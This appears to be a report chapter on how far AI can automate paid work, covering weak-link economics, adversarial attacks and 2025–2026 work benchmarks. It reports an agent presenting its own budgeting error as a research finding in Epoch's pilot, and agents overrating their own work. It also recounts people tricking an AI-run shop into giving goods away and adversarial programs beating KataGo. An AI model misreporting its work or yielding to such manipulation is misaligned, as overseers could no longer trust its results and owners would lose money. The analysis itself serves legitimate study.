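- q₁ to qₙ are the qualities of the n tasks, each between 0 and 1.

Because the qualities multiply, the value of doing one task better depends on how well all the others are done. Raising one task's quality from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.18 × B if the other qualities multiply to 0.9, but only 0.04 × B if they multiply to 0.2.

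Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker has limited time and will spend more of it on the remaining tasks once a machine takes one over. Suppose a caterer has 8 hours for four tasks, and the quality of each is the number of hours she spends on it divided by 4, up to a maximum of 1. She spends 2 hours on each, so each quality is 0.5 and the output, their product, is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent of the maximum. If a machine takes over one task and does it at a quality of only 0.3, she has 2 hours 40 minutes for each of the other three. Their quality rises to 0.67, and the output rises to about 9 percent.

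The machine is worse at its task than the caterer is, but the firm still gains by using it. Ignoring costs, the firm would gain from any machine with a quality above about 0.21. A second machine would need a quality of about 0.30, and a third would have to be perfect, because by then the caterer would do both of her remaining tasks perfectly. So whether a machine matches a person at a task, in the sense that a buyer would choose it, depends partly on who does the other tasks.

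Gans and Goldfarb criticise the common indices that rate each task's exposure to automation separately and then add up the ratings, because such indices overstate how many workers machines displace when tasks depend on one another. In their model, workers' income can rise when only some tasks are automated, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Firms may also have to automate several tasks at once or none. For instance, an employer may save a salary only when machines can do everything in the job.

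### The limit set by the remaining work

Across a whole economy, failure at one task rarely makes everything else worthless, so economists use a less extreme formula:

Y = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- x₁ to xₙ are the amounts of each task that get done, with 1 as today's amount.
- w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the tasks, which add up to 1.
- σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

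When σ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes, and the scarcest ones hold back the total. Economists call these tasks weak links. If σ is 0.5, and machines multiply the output of tasks with a combined weight of a by k while the rest stay as they are, the formula becomes

Y = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/k)

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical economy that produces only essays and buildings, and suggests that writing essays 100 times faster might only double its size. With equal weights, the formula gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98.

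Computer scientists call the same expression Amdahl's law. If a faster machine takes over a share a of the original working time, the whole job can get at most 1 ÷ (1 − a) times faster, however fast the machine is. The limit is 10 times for a share of 90 percent and 100 times for 99 percent.

Programmers have already run into this limit. The essay *The Final Bottleneck* observes that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, and that agents have reversed this. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 proposed changes to its code. If review used to take a fifth of a team's time and people still do all of it, the team can become at most five times faster, even if agents write the code instantly.

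Researchers disagree about how much weak links will slow economic growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, and that economic growth came mainly from machines improving at tasks they already did. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1 and that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs.

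A paper co-written by Jones suggests that output could be only 4 percent higher by 2040, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, as Bayesian Investor reports in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones imagines.

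People on either side of this dispute can accept or reject the claim about general intelligence. Machines could match people at 90 percent of paid work while growth stayed modest because the other 10 percent held it back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. Slow growth would therefore be poor evidence that machines had failed to match people at most tasks.

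Much of the remaining work may be physical. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, separate tasks that people can do remotely from those that require physical presence, such as surgery and classroom teaching. Better lesson plans help a school only up to a point, since somebody still has to teach the class. In their main simulation, automating remote tasks raises wages at first, then lowers them as workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off instead of falling.

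### Why the limit encourages firms to replace people

In a forum comment, Gwern instead argues that if the people in a process limit its speed, its owner has a strong reason to replace them with a general system.

If machines take over tasks that fill 95 percent of a job's working time and do them 1,000 times faster, the whole job goes 19.6 times faster. Doubling the machines' speed would raise this only to 19.8, but letting them take over half of the remaining human work would raise it to 38.5. The remaining work is also likely to be a mixture of small, unrelated tasks, like the biologist's slides, that wouldn't be worth building separate systems for. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* similarly argues that firms have an incentive to automate people's work as long as those people earn significant wages.

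But an incentive doesn't make the last tasks easy. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn new tasks from accumulating data. In the model, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks as a power of time. As an invented example, if the share is inversely proportional to time and people do half the tasks after 10 years, they still do a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 40, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

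Some of the remaining work may not depend on ability. Cold Takes' *weak point in most important century full automation* describes a scenario in which AI systems can design and run experiments but can't get regulatory clearance for them. A more general machine would have the same problem. Gwern's argument is best read as a prediction that specialised systems will increase the demand for general ones, which gives little indication of how soon anyone can build them.

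### Uneven machines and people's wages

Current AI is much better than people at some things and much worse at others. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) studies how this unevenness affects wages when machines pass the problems they can't solve to people.

In their model, every problem requires two kinds of knowledge, one in which the machine is stronger than people and one in which it is weaker. An insurance claim, for example, might require knowledge of policy wording, where the machine is stronger, and of local circumstances, where people are. They also assume that all people have the same knowledge, that machines are plentiful compared with human time, and that answering a machine's question takes a fixed part of a person's day, whether or not she can help.

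The results depend on how well people and machines can combine what they know. If they can exchange only complete answers, a person helps only when she could have solved the whole problem alone. If they can combine partial answers, the machine can interpret the policy while she supplies the local facts, and they can solve problems that neither could solve alone.

The next table gives an example in which each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1 in each kind of knowledge, with all values equally likely. The person knows enough to handle difficulties up to 0.5 in policy wording and 0.8 in local circumstances. The last two columns give the chance that she can help when the machine is stuck.

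| Machine's knowledge (policy, local) | Problems it can't solve (%) | She helps, complete answers only (%) | She helps, combining partial answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4 | 64 | 31 | 56 |
| 1.0, 0.4 | 60 | 33 | 67 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 46 | 22 | 39 |

When machines do the routine work and pass the questions they can't answer to people, a person's wage rises with her chance of answering them, because a question she can't answer wastes her time. If the machine improves at what it already does well, it stops sending her questions she couldn't have answered, so her time becomes more valuable. Ide and Talamàs prove that this always raises labour income. If the machine improves where it is weak and partial answers can be combined, labour income always falls, because the machine stops sending her questions she could have helped with.

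With complete answers only, improving the machine where it is weak makes her less useful in this example, but it can make her more useful in others. Suppose a machine gets stuck on 50 problems, and she can solve 10 of them (20 percent). The machine then learns to solve 20 of the 50, only 2 of which she could have solved. She can now solve 8 of the remaining 30 (27 percent).

Ide and Talamàs conclude that the best AI for workers may sometimes be deliberately uneven, as weak as possible where people are strong. Whether it should be uneven depends on how well people and machines can combine partial answers, which they say researchers still need to measure.

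More important for the claim about general intelligence, a firm in this model can profit from a machine with serious gaps. But the model assumes that a machine always detects when it is stuck. The agents that wrongly recommended paying a freight bill had apparently not detected a problem, so they gave nobody a reason to step in.

### Opponents

People can also attack weak links. Jones warns that damaging a single link can do great harm, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system.

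Tests of AI usually measure how often a machine succeeds on typical cases, but an opponent can choose the cases where it fails. Suppose a program that approves refunds makes the wrong decision on one request in a thousand. If customers are honest, the shop hardly notices. A thief who discovers what triggers the mistake can send that request all day, to every shop that uses the program. People fall for tricks too, but ten clerks won't all believe the same story, and one who has been fooled can warn the others.

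Trade, negotiation, law and security all involve opponents who look for mistakes they can exploit. A supplier looks for a buyer who overpays, and a lawyer looks for a clause that the other side misread. A machine's average performance can therefore be a poor guide to whether it matches people in such work.

The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays better than the best human players. Their program lost to amateurs, yet it beat KataGo in most games by leading it into positions that KataGo badly misjudged. One of the researchers, a good amateur player, learned the method and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help.

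Researchers then tried to repair the weakness by training programs on the positions that had caused trouble, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and building one with a different kind of neural network. These defences helped against the original attack, but in 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues showed that newly trained attackers could still beat every defended program they tested.

Go is a simple setting, with a fixed board and complete rules, but the opponent still introduced variation. Preparing KataGo for known tricks did not prepare it for the next one, which is the difficulty that the argument's first premise describes. A person who lost this way would probably see what had happened and play differently next time, but KataGo did not learn between games.

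General-purpose models have similar weaknesses. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free items, it sold some goods for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. Later versions ran the shop better, but journalists who tried a similar AI-run shop in their newsroom persuaded the AI to give its stock away.

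The customers in these trials were curious and knew they were dealing with an AI, the sums were small, and the models are now old. But the trials suggest that a machine with a wide range of abilities can still be easy to trick. So the need to handle opponents is only partly an argument for general intelligence, because a machine may also need to remember who has tricked it and question plausible stories.

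Some protections are simple. A shop can require a manager's approval before its agent gives a discount of more than 10 percent. This doesn't count as simplifying the environment for the purposes of the claim, because many shops already set the same limit for human staff.

### Passing exceptions to people

Firms don't need a machine that can handle every case if people can take over the difficult ones, as Waymo's remote staff do when a car gets stuck. Suppose an insurer pays £20 to have a person settle a claim. A machine reads each claim for £1 and passes 30 percent of them to people, who need £25 worth of time for each because they have to read the machine's notes as well. It also settles 1 percent of claims wrongly without anyone noticing, at a cost of £400 each. The average cost per claim is

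£1 + 0.30 × £25 + 0.01 × £400 = £12.50

The insurer saves £7.50 per claim, even though the machine can't handle nearly a third of claims. If dishonest customers learn to fool it and unnoticed mistakes rise to 4 percent, the average cost becomes £24.50, and the insurer would be better off using people for every claim. With these numbers, the insurer breaks even when unnoticed mistakes reach just under 3 percent of claims.

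Unnoticed mistakes therefore matter more than the number of exceptions. Passing claims to people works well if the machine's failures fall into recognisable types, as some of Astra's failures on ShellBench might. But it works badly against an opponent, who will look for a claim that the machine confidently approves. The insurer could also have people check a random sample of claims, which would cost more but make fraud riskier.

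Counting claims also exaggerates how much work the machine has taken over. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 claims are easy and take a person 10 minutes each, while the other 200 take an hour each. A machine that settles all the easy ones handles 80 percent of the claims but saves only 40 percent of the paid time. If the hard claims took half an hour each, it would save 57 percent.

The machine receives every insurance claim and picks out the difficult ones itself. Customers send in the same claims as before and the insurer still settles all of them, so the machine's environment is no narrower. A defender of the thesis could fairly object if people sorted the claims beforehand, because they would be supplying the flexibility that the machine lacked.

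Exceptions therefore give no good reason to believe the version of the claim about most tasks. That version is false if easy cases take up more than half of the paid time across the economy and specialised systems can recognise and handle them cheaply enough. Machines could then match people at most paid work without general intelligence or a simplified environment, even if they could never handle some exceptions.

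The version about whole jobs still holds. An insurer that automates 57 percent of the paid time may need fewer than half as many people, but those who remain have a job that no machine can do, handling only the claims that nobody could prepare a machine for.

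## Tests of AI on paid work

It is hard to settle by argument how much paid work consists of cases that machines can already handle, so several groups have given AI agents work that people do for pay and compared the results with a professional's. The groups had to simplify the work to grade it, and they simplified it in different ways. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the agent received and what the testers left out.

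### The Remote Labor Index

The test closest to a real market is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork, at an average of $41 each, and kept 240 projects. Each has a brief, input files and the work the freelancer delivered. An agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the same thing.

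One project is to make a new version of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model and as photorealistic pictures in two colours of gold. Another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, given only the voiceover. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less. The median price was $200 and the average was $633.

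Three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but dropped them because an agent could satisfy every item and still deliver a design that no professional would hand in.

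When the benchmark launched, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a best rate of 15.8 percent for July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a news report from the Dutch outlet Welingelichte Kringen, cites 41.3 percent from the 10 November leaderboard.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate (%) | Projects passed |
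|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | 99 |

Some press reports gave 16.1 percent for July. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1 percent matches 35 passes out of 218, and 15.8 percent matches 38 out of 240, so the evaluators probably judged the remaining 22 projects later and passed three.

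The test has only 240 projects, so chance affects the scores. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error on 41.3 percent would be about 6 points either way. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, second and third in November with 21.3 and 20.8 percent, are one project apart, but Fable 5.2's lead over both is far too large to be due to chance.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling fits the table. The claim about remote work is a forecast, and the doubling can't support it for long because two more doublings would take the score past 100 percent.

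### Which projects succeed

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* sorts the failures of the agents tested at launch by type, and some projects failed in more than one way. The work looked amateurish in 45.6 percent of failed projects and was incomplete in 35.7 percent, for example because a video stopped early. Agents delivered corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6 percent. In 14.8 percent, parts of the work contradicted each other, as when a house's design changed from one view to the next. The few successes mostly involved creating sound effects, logos, advertisements or written reports, separating a voice from music, or looking up data.

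Welingelichte Kringen repeats that list of successes for November. It adds that agents still struggle most with projects whose many files must fit together, such as building plans, and that they often fail at programming. The list of successes dates from when the best agent passed six projects, so it may not be representative of the 99 that Fable 5.2 passed.

The July examples include near misses. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' rings, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered with the picture was a malformed, untextured block. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work and found out later that it didn't include a usable design.

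The developers had the same problem when they tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge was an agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. They adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3 percent. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 percent for the human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

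The Center for AI Safety says this is because a judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them properly, which is what agents are worst at. So without human inspection, the better models' work would have seemed two to three times as good as it was. A buyer has to pay for this inspection, and the automation rate doesn't include the cost.

### What a pass is worth to a buyer

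Whether a buyer would choose the machine also depends on its total cost. The RLI developers do measure savings. Their "autoflation" is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing all the projects:

1 − (sum of the cheapest successful option for each project ÷ sum of what the professionals charged)

When an agent fails a project, the formula uses the professional's price for that project. If professionals charge $600 for each of ten projects and an agent completes one of them for $60, the total falls from $6,000 to $5,460, a saving of 9 percent. But the formula leaves out the cost of the agent's nine failed attempts, so the saving applies only to a buyer who knows beforehand which project to give to the agent.

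A buyer who doesn't know this has to try the machine first, check the result and hire a freelancer if it fails. This saves money only if

c < p × H

where c is the cost of running the agent and checking its work, p is the chance that it succeeds, and H is the freelancer's price. For a project at the median price of $200, c has to be below $32 at Fable 5's rate and below $83 at Fable 5.2's. For a project at the average price of $633, the limits are $100 and $261. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. At that price, trying it first would have lost money even on the average project. With Fable 5.2's success rate and the same $150, the buyer of an average project would have about $111 left for checking. These figures assume that an agent is as likely to succeed at expensive projects as at cheap ones, and that every run uses its full budget, which many do not.

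The automation rate may also understate the agents' ability. To score 100 percent, an agent would have to equal or beat the professional on every project, and a second, equally skilled freelancer would surely fall short on some of them. If the developers hired a second group of freelancers to do the same projects, that group's rate would be the right standard for judging whether an agent is as good as a person, and it could be well below 100 percent. Some clients would also accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

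### How the simplification works

Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and ended with 23. They excluded physical work, such as local photography; work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results; and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as programming a website's back end. They also excluded projects that required contact with people, such as tutoring and customer service.

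Leaving work out reduces what the score covers but doesn't change how hard the remaining projects are. Those projects are easier than ordinary freelance work because the freelancers who had done them also supplied the briefs and files, and the developers asked them for clarification where something was missing. An agent therefore never has to deal with a client who forgot to mention the size of the logo or who changes his mind after seeing a draft.

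Freelance work is fairly self-contained, because a client who hires a stranger for a few days has to describe the job clearly enough for a stranger to follow. The clients here wrote their descriptions for human freelancers. The test removes the conversation with the client and some awkward file formats from an ordinary freelancer's setting, but keeps most of the rest. It leaves out much more of an employee's setting.

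### How much of the rise came from the set-up

The agents tested in July 2026 worked under much better conditions than those tested in October 2025. At launch, the testers allowed at most $30 per project. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the original set-ups also gave agents one hour in total and included little of the software that the projects required. Popular design programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktop that the testers provided.

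By July the time limit was 24 hours. Agents had more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics processor where a project needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The developers also stopped using their own harness. They ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the harnesses those companies sell to programmers, and added a tool for clicking and typing in ordinary programs.

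They also added a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. This separate agent inspects each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results. The same critic reviews rings, adverts and floor plans, so it isn't tailored to a particular task. It presumably shares some of the AI judge's weaknesses, since both have to find faults by operating software.

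It is unclear how much of the increase came from these changes, but they can't explain all of it. Brand and Burnham report that the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same harness with the same kind of critic, and Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects. On the November leaderboard, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. Unless the testers changed the conditions between those two runs, the newer model was much better at the work. The developers could measure the effect of the set-up by rerunning a 2025 model with the 2026 budget, software and critic.

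### Longer projects are not harder

On METR's software tasks, models succeed less often the longer a task takes a person. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the RLI, where success rates stay flat or rise slightly with the time the professional needed. Agents fail at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a game that runs in real time, but finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

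This is evidence against forecasting automation from task length alone. The assumption that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work fits tasks whose steps are similar. In a mixed set of projects, success depends more on whether the project contains something the agent can't do at all. Likewise, in ShellBench, one model's failures clustered on particular errands. Long projects may therefore not be where people keep their advantage longest.

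### Office work with everything supplied

OpenAI's test GDPval covers more occupations than the RLI. OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to American output and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client from a price list, following international standards that she is expected to look up. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

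Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of these comparisons and tied 14 percent. Its combined score of 74 percent was the highest in February 2026. Judges preferred the model's work to the expert's more than twice as often as the reverse. If the two had been equally good and still tied 14 percent of the time, each would have won 43 percent and scored 57 percent.

Since then OpenAI has built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 points higher on this test than GPT-6 Astra did. That gain could be from a starting score of 20 percent or 80 percent, so it doesn't show how close the model is to professionals.

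GDPval provides only the instructions and reference files needed for each task. APEX-Agents, a test by the recruiting firm Mercor, instead places the agent in a simulated office full of duplicate files, half-finished projects and papers about other clients. Former investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours each. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under European law, and the folder also contains privacy laws from elsewhere. An AI model grades the answers against a list of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, 30 percent.

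The clutter may not explain the whole gap between 74 and 30 percent, because the two tests differ in other ways. Mercor's experts used AI models to make the tasks harder, so the tasks may be harder than ordinary office work. Grading against a list of required facts is also stricter than asking graders which of two documents they prefer. Brand and Burnham suspect that the harness also held the models back by making them manage 79 unfamiliar tools when they could have written ordinary code.

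The RLI also supplies all the necessary information, so missing context can't explain why its top score in the same month was only 4 percent. The difference from GDPval probably came from the kind of output, since GDPval mostly asks for text, spreadsheets and slides, while the RLI asks for animations and 3D models. Nine months later a model passed 41.3 percent of the RLI projects, which no one had simplified. Visual work was therefore a temporary obstacle for most of the projects that went from fail to pass.

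### Why self-contained tasks don't add up to a job

Brand and Burnham expect higher scores on all these tests to go with more useful AI, but they don't think even perfect scores would show that machines could do whole jobs. The agent in each test gets one fixed request and delivers one result. An employee asks what her manager really wants, shows a draft, and learns halfway through that the budget has changed. She also knows company policies that nobody would think to put in a request. Brand and Burnham predict that people in the occupations the tests cover would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

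The same point limits what the scores show about single tasks, because preparing a self-contained request is paid work too. Suppose an employee who knows the background can do a task in seven hours. If she gives it to a machine instead, she spends an hour collecting the files and writing instructions, and another hour checking the result. In the 26 percent of cases where the machine fails, she also has to do the whole task herself. On average she spends 3.8 hours per task and saves 3.2. If the background is scattered over old emails and colleagues' memories, so that preparing the request takes four hours, she spends 6.8 hours on average and saves almost nothing, even with the same machine and the same success rate.

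A few hours of context can therefore determine whether a buyer would choose the AI, so tests in which the agent has to collect the context itself are more informative about employees' work.

The research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a set of long assignments of this kind, in November 2026. The best score was about 12 percent. That fits the idea that agents have difficulty finding context, but agents also have more chances to fail on longer assignments, and a strict grader can fail good work over a small omission, as on ShellBench.

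### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that Epoch AI staff had done, mostly from his own job. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended the trial to tasks that Epoch does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools as the staff do, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65 percent of the items on the grading lists.

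An agent can score 65 percent without finishing any tasks, for example by meeting 13 of the 20 requirements in each of five tasks. That is close to what happened. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

It also doesn't mean that a person could finish the work in 35 percent of the usual time. The agents may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take longest. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. To avoid publishing a false result, a researcher would have to notice the mistake, run that part of the experiment again and rewrite the conclusions.

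Agents did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked to make one in the same style. Its chart was so crowded that readers would have struggled to find the point, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The model had the context in this case but didn't infer from it what Epoch considers a good chart. New employees often learn such things from examples, and the argument about general intelligence depends on this kind of adaptation.

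Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once machines can do them will always contain mostly tasks that machines fail, so its score can't show what share of Epoch's work machines have taken over.

In a follow-up from 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. A week earlier, Fable 5.2 had topped the RLI with 41.3 percent. The two results are compatible, since a model can satisfy many freelance clients and still fall short of what one employer expects across several kinds of work. But Epoch is a small research organisation with unusually demanding work, so the average office's standard may be easier to meet.

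### OpenAI's figures for its own research

AI companies can observe agents doing the companies' everyday work, which hasn't been simplified for a test. In October 2026, OpenAI said that agents did 46 percent of its research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and 35 percent of those of four to eight hours.

If the longer tasks took about twice as long on average and agents had the same chance of getting stuck in every minute, the second figure would be the square of the first, or about 21 percent. The actual drop is smaller. As in the RLI, a task's length seems to matter less than its content.

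OpenAI reported these figures about its own product, and they depend heavily on how it chose and counted the tasks. If researchers mainly hand over tasks they expect an agent to manage, the share for all their work would be lower. AI research also suits agents unusually well because so much of it is programming, and the people assigning the tasks know better than almost anyone how to instruct an agent. Even so, more than half of the tasks in both groups needed some human help, which makes it doubtful that agents could do most such work alone in workplaces without these advantages.

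### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, tests AI agents on multi-step professional assignments at three levels of difficulty. In the June 2026 results, reported in the Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, the best agent was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. It passed 24.0 percent of the tasks and earned 42.8 percent of the marks with partial credit. Most agents passed no tasks at the hardest level.

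GPT-5.5 also ran in two other harnesses and passed 23.0 and 21.1 percent, so the harness made little difference to its pass rate here. Its best partial score, 45.8 percent, came in the harness where it passed 23.0 percent. A buyer who can repair incomplete work might prefer that harness to Codex, which had the highest pass rate.

According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI's November claims concern only the partial score. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, at about 5 percent of the estimated cost per task. Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which another model was substituted for Fable. The missing tasks probably don't change which model leads. If Fable scored more than about 26 percent on the 113 tasks, even full marks on the other nine wouldn't have closed the gap, and weaker models were already scoring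 around 40 percent in June.

According to the same claims, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 were nearly equal on this test. On the RLI, however, Fable 5.2 passed twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra. A single measure of ability at paid work could not explain both results. A firm choosing between the two models would need to know which test its work more closely resembled, and the difference in cost could matter more than a difference of a few points.

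IBTimes UK also reports OpenAI's result on AA-AnalystAgent, a test in which a model has to find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, such as California's spending on medical transport under its public health insurance scheme. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly in all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt is therefore between 62.5 percent, if it always fails the same questions, and about 91 percent, if its mistakes are random. So current models can often find context when it is in documents and the question has a definite answer, but an unwritten preference about charts is harder to find.

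### What the results support

All the leading agents in these tests are versions of a few general-purpose models. Anthropic's Fable, for example, was used for jewellery, animation and planning experiments without a separate version for each. This is some evidence for the view that wide automation needs a fairly general machine, and a forecaster who expected a separate system for each occupation would not have predicted it.

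The support is limited, because the models' breadth may come from training on thousands of similar exercises. The tests of paid work mostly use familiar kinds of task, unlike ARC-AGI-3. None of them has compared a general model with a specialised system built for the same job. Software made only for floor plans might outperform Fable 5.2 on them at a tenth of the cost, and the RLI leaderboard wouldn't show it.

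Scores also tend to be lower where the agent has to find out for itself what the work requires, but the tests with less context are often also longer, more strictly graded or deliberately harder. An experiment could separate these effects by giving two groups of agents the same hundred real assignments from several firms. One group would get a complete brief for each assignment. The other would get only the manager's original message, access to the firm's files and a colleague who answers questions. The same people would grade all the work without knowing which group produced it. If the second group did nearly as well, the complete briefs in today's tests would be making testing easier without raising scores much. If it did much worse, a good deal of AI's apparent success in office work would depend on someone having simplified the assignment first.

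None of these tests includes physical work, follows an agent through a year with the same client, or makes anyone pay for mistakes. Over a year, a freelancer would learn what the client likes, and the client would learn when to trust the freelancer. An ugly logo and a floor plan with a wall in the wrong place both count as one failed project, though the second could cost the client thousands. A professional who makes that mistake may have to correct it for free or may lose the client. A buyer who relies on an agent has to arrange and pay for someone to take on that risk.

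The table lists the tests roughly from the most to the least simplified. The percentages measure different things and come from different months, so only large differences mean much.

| Test | What the agent receives | What remains simplified | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A full request and only the files it needs | One request, one answer, no clutter | 74% as good as the expert's work or better (February 2026) |
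| Remote Labor Index | A complete brief and input files from a real project | No contact with the client; results that evaluators can inspect in a browser | 41.3% of projects (November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Set professional assignments with several steps | Fixed tasks and scoring | 24.0% of tasks (June 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | A full request in a cluttered simulated office | No web access; mostly written answers with known facts | 30% (February 2026) |
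| GDPx | A long assignment without the context | Work set for a test | About 12% (November 2026) |
| Epoch's own tasks | Regular work of a research group, with context to gather | Separate tasks, not a continuing job | 65% of requirements, no work fit to use unrevised (October 2026) |
| OpenAI's research tasks | The company's everyday research | Nothing for the test, but the work suits software agents | 46% without help at 2–4 hours, 35% at 4–8 hours (October 2026) |
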